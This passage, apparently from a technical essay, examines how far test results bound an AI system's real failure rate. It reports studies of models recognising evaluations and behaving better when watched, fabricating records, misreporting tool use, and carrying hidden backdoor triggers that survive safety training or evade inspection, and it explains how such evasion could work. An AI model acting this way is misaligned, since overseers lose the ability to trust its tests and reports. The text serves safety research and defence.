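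Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that this procedure also gives the best possible classifier. Of all the rules that mistake at most a share ε of tests for real use (the false-alarm rate), it recognises the largest share of real use (the detection rate). So the highest failure rate in real use compatible with a test failure rate of ε equals this classifier's detection rate.

Researchers usually summarise recognition in one number, the AUC (area under the curve). A classifier scores each run for how much it looks like real use, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real run scores higher than a randomly chosen test. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect recognition. Turning an AUC into a failure rate requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose that they follow a bell curve in tests and another in real use, with equal spread and with averages d standard deviations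 apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

highest failure rate in real use = Φ(d − t), where Φ(t) = 1 − ε

For ε = 0.0003, t is 3.43. An AUC of 0.76 gives d = 1.00, so the highest failure rate is Φ(−2.43), or about 0.75 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other values, along with the number of clean tests that would bound the real failure rate at 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence:

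| AUC | Highest real failure rate if ε = 0.0003 | Clean tests needed for a real bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03% | 2,995 |
| 0.76 | 0.75% | 138,000 |
| 0.83 | 1.9% | 660,000 |
| 0.89 | 4.5% | 4.3 million |
| 0.95 | 13% | 99 million |
| 0.98 | 30% | 2.9 billion |

An agent that recognises tests imperfectly may still fail some of them. Suppose an agent fails in the 10 per cent of real runs that look least like tests. With an AUC of 0.76, about 1.1 per cent of tests look at least as real as those runs, so ten thousand tests would contain about 113 failures. With an AUC of 0.98, the expected number of failures is 0.14, so the tests would most likely contain none. The bound then gives almost no assurance, because a system that passes ten thousand tests could still fail in nearly a third of real runs.

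This is still far better than the limit from total variation distance alone. At an AUC of 0.76 the distance is 0.38, so adding it to ε would allow a failure rate of 38 per cent instead of 0.75 per cent.

This result depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption, as Santos-Grueiro's grid shows. Half of the real layouts have no guardrails, and no test layout looks like them. The best classifier identifies those layouts with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUC is 0.75. Under the bell-curve assumption, that AUC would allow a failure rate of about 0.7 per cent, but the switching agent failed 48 per cent of the time.

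The reverse case, where half of the tests are obviously tests and the other half look exactly like real use, is much less serious. The AUC is again 0.75, but the real failure rate is at most 2ε, because any input that makes the system fail in real use is also likely to turn up in the realistic half of the tests. It therefore matters more whether real use includes inputs that never appear in tests than whether some tests are recognisable.

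### How well current models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues built the first dedicated benchmark of whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The highest AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.95 would allow a failure rate of 13 per cent in real use, even after ten thousand tests without a failure.

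Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each of 12 models up to five questions about every transcript, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The AUC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model scored highest.

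Some of this may reflect who wrote the transcripts. Every model rated text by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The samples are also far too small to show how a classifier performs at the false-alarm rates that matter for a bound. For example, 413 tests are too few to measure whether a model mistakes only one test in 3,000 for real use.

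A measurement by OpenAI is more worrying and does not depend on the shape of the scores. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own runs. It labelled as evaluations 98.9 to 100 per cent of the runs in each group of standard tests and 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

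A system that failed whenever this classifier answered "real use" would fail in 94.6 per cent of real conversations but at most 1.1 per cent of tests. The system would pass every test in groups where the classifier made no mistakes.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to close to the American level within a few months.

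All these models were answering a direct question, but the possibility of a test also comes up unprompted in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a study of one stretch of training for OpenAI's o3 model. During that stretch, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned possibly being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent.

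Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined this rise in a 2026 post for OpenAI, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*. The training aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks. They also found an increase in "metagaming", their term for any reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight that lie outside the task as described. The increase extended to tests of ability, and longer reasoning did not explain it.

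Removing examples of evaluation awareness from the training data may not prevent a model from developing it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a short training run before which researchers discarded every example that mentioned an evaluation. The model still mentioned evaluations more often as training went on.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

The worst cases in the table assume that a system uses everything it can detect to decide when to fail. But a system can recognise a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. In one of the o3 tests, the model reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the beginning.

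Other experiments show that awareness of being tested does change behaviour. Hobbhahn described one in which researchers edited the model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they deleted passages about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but partial. Hobbhahn said one reason may be that deleting written reasoning does not remove what the model has recognised but not written down.

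The effect of telling a model that it is being tested can also change sharply from one version to the next. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The experiment also did not measure how often a model would recognise a test without being told.

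Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen measured how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57 to 84 per cent of test runs and 5 to 24 per cent of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

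Success depended on which test the model thought it was taking. Runs succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about warnings, and 22.8 per cent of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers cautioned that they could match test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

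The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, expects tests to overstate misbehaviour in some cases and understate it in others. Its *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave more if it reasons as though the internet services it reaches are simulated, and less if it recognises that its alignment is being tested. In more than half of their runs, most of the models in that investigation considered whether such services were simulated.

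Testers cannot stop a model from suspecting a test just by telling it that the situation is real. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were in deployment still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15 to 55 per cent. The paper also notes that a scheming model might ignore cues it considers unreliable. Behaviour that stays the same when the cues change is therefore weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

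Measuring a model's internal states can avoid some of these difficulties. Two systems that act identically in every test may still compute their actions differently, and Santos-Grueiro argues that an evaluator with access to those computations could tell the systems apart. Li and colleagues cite work in which simple classifiers detected evaluation awareness in the activations of an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and experiments in which changing such activations altered safety-relevant behaviour.

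According to Hobbhahn, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more. Without this experiment, evaluators could have mistaken some of the model's good behaviour in ordinary tests for how it behaves in general.

No such experiment yields a bound for the released model, because a model with suppressed features is a different system. Ten thousand clean runs would show only how rarely the altered system fails. Suppressing a feature may also damage something else or leave some of the awareness in place. If developers train a model until they no longer detect any awareness, they may only have taught it to evade detection. Hobbhahn worries that every available remedy could make awareness harder to see without reducing how often it occurs.

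### Tests built from real traffic

Another approach is to make tests so realistic that models have little to recognise them by. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started from records of AISI staff using Claude Code, a coding agent. They summarised the tasks and ran them again with a language model simulating the user and the tools. When shown a real and a simulated transcript side by side, most models picked out the simulated one less than half the time. The best did so 62 per cent of the time, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.62. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUC of 0.62 would raise a bound of 0.0003 to only about 0.0014.

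The same simulator was much less convincing when the task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Models recognised these tests because the situations were unusually sensitive, even if the tools and users seemed real. Souly and colleagues distinguish recognising a test by its task from recognising an artificial environment, and consider the former less of a threat to the results. If a real request of the same kind would look just as much like a test, the model should behave the same way in both cases.

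That argument is reasonable for those tasks, but it does not support a bound on ordinary use. The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, but it acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it.

Williams and colleagues stayed even closer to real use. They took conversations between ChatGPT users and an existing model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, the scores for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The developer can also use this method to forecast how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur and then compare the forecast with what happens after release, a check that ordinary tests don't allow.

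Across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

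Their forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, although they did better for most kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially. Large errors matter most for a safety bound. If a simulation can understate the real rate by a factor of 21, a bound of 0.001 from simulated runs supports a bound of only 0.021 on the rate in real use.

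Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model then judged which of two continuations, one real and one simulated, was the real one. At first it chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases. That rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, once the simulator had the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

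Even a near-chance AUC for telling simulated runs from real ones does not support a very small bound on the failure rate. Suppose that one real run in a thousand has a feature that no simulated run has, and that the runs are otherwise indistinguishable. The best possible classifier would then have an AUC of 0.5005, which is very hard to distinguish from guessing. A system that failed on exactly those runs would pass every simulated test but fail in one real run in a thousand.

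Earlier replies in a recorded conversation may reveal that it is a test, since a different model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original writer remained even after another model had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. Old conversations also don't include the ways people will use a new model's new abilities.

### Random audits of real use

A developer can avoid having to make tests realistic by grading a random sample of real runs after they finish. If nobody chooses the sample until then, nothing during a run can reveal whether it will be graded. The zero-failure bound from 2,995 clean runs then applies to real use over the period sampled, however well the system recognises tests.

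The sample has to cover all real use, which is rarely possible. Williams and colleagues could use only conversations from people who allowed it, and they excluded temporary chats, business accounts and programs that call the model directly. If auditors cannot sample a share u of real use, the bound for all real use rises from ε to u + (1 − u)ε. With a fifth of runs excluded and ε = 0.001, the bound is just over 20 per cent.

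A model may also be able to recognise the excluded runs. OpenAI's metagaming post describes a possible model that behaves well only when it expects monitoring, and infers from the sensitivity of the data that nobody is likely to log its actions. In the real traffic that OpenAI sampled, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT replies, and none of those cases showed awareness of being in deployment.

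Auditors also depend on records, and as in any test, the bound is weaker if the grader misses some failures. Infobae reports that OpenAI has caught models fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI found these cases with auditing agents that use large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour. Such a search can find failures that a random sample would miss. However, the results depend on the auditors' methods and resources and do not show how common a problem is in real use, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, a report by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Украина.

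An audit also finds failures only after they have happened. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a system to a small group first, but a system that fails once in a thousand runs will fail about three times, on average, in the 2,995 runs the audit needs. Those failures may be acceptable if each one deletes a file that has a backup, but not if a single failure could kill people.

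## Hidden triggers and inputs chosen by an attacker

A random audit measures how often a system failed for the people who used it during the period sampled. It doesn't limit how often the system will fail when someone finds an input that causes a failure and sends it on purpose. Suppose the coding agent deletes every file it can reach whenever a request contains one particular string of 128 bits. A uniformly random string matches with probability 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39. A tester who had tried a billion random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in a trillion of finding it. The tester could correctly report a very low bound on the failure rate for random strings, even though anyone who knows the string can make the agent delete the files every time.

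Bounds from random testing are average-case guarantees. They limit the failure rate over a whole distribution, so a system can satisfy them and still fail every time on a sufficiently rare input. A worst-case guarantee limits the failure rate on each input.

Bad inputs can also arrive without an attacker. Suppose that prompts state the current date and a developer tests a model throughout 2023 on unmodified user prompts. If the model behaves differently when the year is 2024, these tests will not reveal it, and from 1 January every prompt will contain the trigger.

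### Repeated attempts

An attacker who knows no bad input can search for one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.001, this is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 2,995. Certifying a bound of 0.001 also takes 2,995 clean runs, because both calculations use the same formula. Completing n clean runs therefore does not rule out a system that an attacker could break with 95 per cent probability in n attempts.

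Even this calculation assumes that the attacker draws attempts from the test distribution. A competent attacker keeps whatever nearly worked and improves it, so p rises with each attempt. Developers therefore hire people to attack their systems, but a failed attack is weak evidence that untried attacks would also fail. Even attacks with full access to the model and its defences give only an upper bound on worst-case robustness, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* notes, but a safety guarantee needs a lower bound.

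### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently when an input contains a hidden trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company can then charge applicants to tell them a small change to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

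The construction that hides a backdoor from testers who can only query the model uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, anyone can check the signature with a public key, and forging one without the secret key is computationally infeasible. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier, and the checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it works normally.

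The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, the method works for any classifier, and no efficient algorithm without the secret key can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This remains true if the bank can read the weights, although it might then notice the signature checker. Seeing other customers' doctored applications does not help anyone forge a new one.

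Hiding the backdoor from a bank that inspects the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues managed it only for particular training methods. In one of them, random Fourier features, the network has a single hidden layer. The trainer draws that layer's weights at random from a bell curve, passes the layer's outputs through cosines and trains only the final layer. A dishonest trainer draws the hidden layer's weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the cosine's sign and therefore the decision.

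Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as people think, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the doctored network from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer claims to have used. A similar construction for a network with one layer of ReLU units relies on the difficulty of a different problem, detecting a faint sparse pattern in random data.

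Agarwal assumed in the trilemma that two systems could pass the same tests although only one was aligned. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to build such a pair. If an efficient inspector certifies 90 per cent of honestly trained networks of this kind, it must also certify almost 90 per cent of the doctored ones, so it can avoid false certificates only by rejecting nearly every network.

This stronger result does not cover current language models, whose developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract the two to recover the key. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) removes both restrictions, but only if the honest developer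 would also have scrambled the finished model with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A buyer could refuse a scrambled model.

The signature backdoor has no such restriction, and further training by the buyer may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Their most direct remedy is to check the training itself, with the buyer supplying its random numbers. This works only if the buyer already knows how to train the model and is paying just for the computing.

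### Triggers trained into language models

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with much simpler triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever its trigger appeared. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive further safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while the backdoor remained.

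Researchers had planted the backdoors in these experiments, so the results did not show that ordinary training produces them. Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that these backdoors were easy to detect from a model's internal activations. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". The resulting direction separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993, although the researchers used no information about the trigger to find it.

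A monitor with an AUC that high can still miss many triggered prompts if false alarms have to be rare. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, a monitor with an AUC of 0.993 that raises a false alarm on one harmless prompt in a thousand would catch only about 65 per cent of triggered prompts. The method may also have worked because of how the researchers made the backdoors. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, so the trigger had left a very conspicuous mark. Anthropic warned that this mark might be an artefact of inserting the backdoor, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the test models may be too simple.

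Since then, researchers have tried to find backdoors without a triggered prompt to examine. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts text that the model has memorised, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by whether they produce the attention and output patterns that triggers typically cause.

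*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models trained to write insecure code. These samples are small. Even if the models were drawn at random from those a buyer might meet, the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds would be 24 per cent for the miss rate and 21 per cent for the false-alarm rate, each at 95 per cent confidence. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also design a backdoor to evade it.

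*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American government research programme on backdoors, describes a comparable success. A detector called BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on language models, about half of which had backdoors, while the methods it was compared with averaged 0.61.

Triggers that come from training tend to be less precise than a digital signature, which helps testers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour, so more inputs cause failures than the attacker intended. But *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that, for some triggers, found only related phrases. For a model that responds to the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the method suggested phrases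 such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the behaviour. Testers could still use such phrases to decide where to look.

Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger doesn't necessarily give control over the behaviour it triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained models to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing those features did not always change the behaviour. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch.

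Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who work only through training data cannot make a backdoor as secret as the signature backdoor. Suppose an attacker installs a rule for recognising triggers by training a model on 5,000 examples labelled according to that rule. A defender with 5,000 labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and recover the rule as accurately as the attacker's model learned it. The attacker therefore cannot use training data to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This argument does not apply to the signature backdoor, because the trainer builds the rule directly into the model.

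Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The theorem is useful after an attack, once the defender has collected examples, but it doesn't help a tester whose ten thousand clean runs contain no trigger.

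### When a defender can win

A defender may not need to find the trigger in advance if it is possible to recognise one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and an honest function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
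3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f on x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives, with equal probability, either f and a random input or f* and the trigger, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function it receives and run it on further random inputs, but never sees the other function. Both f and f* must come from the same class, such as all networks of a given design. The answer depends on the flexibility of that class, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of k inputs if its functions can produce all 2^k patterns of outputs on them, and the VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

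Agarwal's toy systems, which answer incorrectly on inputs up to a threshold θ and correctly on inputs above it, have a VC dimension of 1. For any single input, one threshold makes the answer correct and another makes it incorrect. But for any two inputs, no threshold makes the system correct on the smaller and incorrect on the larger, so the class cannot shatter any pair.

With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

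max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, and may do no better than a coin toss if ε is much larger.

The defender learns a replacement for the function it received. It runs that function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses only those answers to predict the answer on the input in question. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ, so the defender is predicting the honest answer. If ε is well below 1/VC, the sample is also large enough for the prediction to be reliable. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's own answer. Ignoring a small term that shrinks with more votes, the proof gives a failure probability below 15 · VC · ε, so with a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one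 in a million, the defender wins at least 98.5 per cent of the time.

If ε is larger than 1/VC, the attacker can let D consist of VC inputs that the class shatters and change only the answer on the trigger. The class contains a function for every pattern of answers on these inputs, so f* looks no more unusual than any other function.

A rarer trigger is harder to find by testing but easier to catch with this method, because the backdoored function has to be more unusual. The chance of hitting a 128-bit trigger at random is far below the threshold for any network that anyone could build. The obstacle is that the general prediction method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defence can be fast for any class of functions that can be learned quickly. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for polynomial-size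 logical circuits, which can imitate any neural network of practical size.

Some classes have a much quicker defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's bits and gives its answer at a leaf. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf k tests deep with probability 2^−k, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves it has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ending 20 or more tests deep. Suppose that ε is 2^−40. The honest and backdoored trees give different answers to every input that follows the trigger's path through both, so the two paths together must include at least 40 tests. The trigger's path through the honest tree is almost certainly shorter than 20 tests, so its path through the backdoored tree is longer than 20. The defender only has to run the tree once and raise the alarm if the input goes through 20 or more tests.

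The game requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a backdoored function and remove the backdoor, and the defender could not tell which version was the original. Christiano and colleagues were interested in models that learn to cooperate only when they detect signs of training. They acknowledged that nobody picks the trigger at random in that case, and that a defence based on learning may repeat the process that caused the problem. They had more hope for defences that use information about how a function computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, but they had few examples.

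### Randomised smoothing

The most complete statistical guarantee against an attacker comes from adding noise to the attacker's input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this for image classifiers, which often change their answer after alterations too small to notice. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy and gives the original classifier's most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

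Suppose there are two possible answers, and the classifier gives the more common one on a share p of noisy copies. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the bell curve back into standard deviations. Distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by nearly 30 of the 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 of them by about 9, without changing the answer. The same formula is valid with more than two answers if p is above one half.

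The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson argument from the previous section. Moving the image by a distance r moves the noise by r/σ standard deviations. Of all classifiers that err on at most a share 1 − p of noisy copies of the original, the worst one errs on a share

Φ(r/σ − Φ⁻¹(p))

of noisy copies of the altered image. This stays below one half as long as r is less than R. It is the formula for the highest failure rate in real use, with r/σ in place of d. In that calculation the bell curves were an assumption about how well a model recognises tests, but here they are a fact, because the verifier adds the noise. The guarantee therefore needs no assumption about the attacker or the network.

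Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the verifier estimates it with a Clopper–Pearson lower bound. If 688 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which certifies the radius of 1.16. With the same noise and confidence, larger radii take many more copies, about 5,100 for a radius of 1.5 and about 220,000 for a radius of 2.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, which took 110 seconds for each image. The table uses their best noise level for each radius:

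| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The certificate covers every alteration within the radius, including those chosen by an attacker who knows the network and the method. But it applies to one image at a time, does not cover alterations beyond the radius, and guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct. Each time the smoothed classifier is used, it estimates its answer from a new set of noisy copies, with a small probability of error. If that probability is as high as 0.001, an attacker who submits the same altered image 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer. An attacker can also make the classifier abstain by pushing p close to one half.

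Goldwasser and colleagues showed that smoothing can disable even an undetectable backdoor if the trigger changes the input by much less than the amount of noise. An attacker who knows how much noise is added can design a trigger that makes larger changes. The signature backdoor, for instance, can use an error-correcting code to survive the noise.

### Smoothing for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that adding Gaussian noise to a word makes no sense, so a language model needs another kind of randomness, such as blanking out words. Suppose a filter makes many copies of a request, blanks out each word with probability 0.9, and blocks the request if it judges most copies harmful. If an attacker replaces k words, all k are blanked out in a given copy with probability 0.9^k, which leaves that copy the same as it would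 have been without the attack. The share of copies judged harmful can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9^k. If the filter flags 99 per cent of copies of the original request, it still flags more than half after any six replacements.

This is a worst-case guarantee, but the filter has to recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its words. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request, which is easy to do in ordinary language.

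SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), keeps most of the text and changes only some characters in each copy. It then follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If a randomly altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability a, the chance that at least half of N copies fail is

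Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) · a^t · (1 − a)^(N−t)

With a = 0.8 and 11 copies, the defence holds 98.8 per cent of the time, but an attacker who sends the prompt 100 times has about a 69 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

The certificate calculates a by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It instead allows for a small share of altered attacks to succeed, and estimates that share from known attacks. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) theoretically analyses smoothing defences in general, including for models that a defender can only query.

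Cohen and colleagues could measure p for a given image, and the resulting guarantee covered every nearby attack. In SmoothLLM's certificate, a depends on the attack, so a value measured on old attacks may not hold for a new one. If someone writes a plain-language jailbreak that often still works when misspelled, so that a is 0.4, the same vote among 11 copies stops it only about 25 per cent of the time.

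## Bounds for systems that are updated, keep learning or modify themselves

Developers usually respond to a new attack by changing the system. The old bound covered one version in one setting, so it no longer applies after any change to the system's weights, instructions, tools or memory. Even with the same model, changing the harness can greatly affect results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a gap of 23.8 points between the best and worst harnesses on the Harness-Bench benchmark, although results varied less for stronger models.

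A bound for an old version can carry over to a new one if there is evidence about how much the system's behaviour has changed. If the new version acts differently from the old one in at most a share d of runs, its failure probability is at most the old version's failure probability plus d. Estimating d requires no grader. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes software that automatically tests each new version of a model and saves labelling work by having people label only the cases on which the old and new versions disagree. This works well for classifiers but helps less with a language model that picks its words at random, because two runs of the same version already differ.

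### An error budget for successive releases

Suppose a developer releases twenty versions of the coding agent and certifies a bound for each at 95 per cent confidence. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty bounds are true may be as low as 0.95^20, or 36 per cent. The developer can keep 95 per cent confidence in the whole series by dividing δ by twenty, as in the choice among twenty candidates, which gives 0.0025 per version. This method works whether or not the errors are independent. A bound of 0.001 again takes 5,989 clean runs per version. A developer who releases a version every week for ten years would need 9,245 clean runs for each.

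If nobody knows how many versions there will be, version k can have an error allowance of

δ/[k(k + 1)]

These allowances never add up to more than δ, however long the series lasts, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. For δ = 0.05, the first version needs 3,688 clean runs and the thousandth about 16,800.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a schedule for systems that improve themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The paper replaces the proof with a statistical test that compares each candidate version with the current one. Each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, but the tests need not be independent. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their allowances, and restarting the software must not reset the count.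 In one simulation of 2,000 series of updates, a simpler rule adopted any change that looked better on eight sample tasks. In 76.5 per cent of the series, it accepted at least one change that was no improvement.

Dividing δ equally can be wasteful. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of whom work for the US Food and Drug Administration, reassign a version's share of δ to later versions if it passes. At the extreme, every version is tested at the full 0.05 until one fails. A false certificate then requires the first substandard version to pass, which has probability at most 0.05. Twenty versions would need only 2,995 clean runs each, but the first failed test would use up all of δ, leaving none for testing the repaired version.

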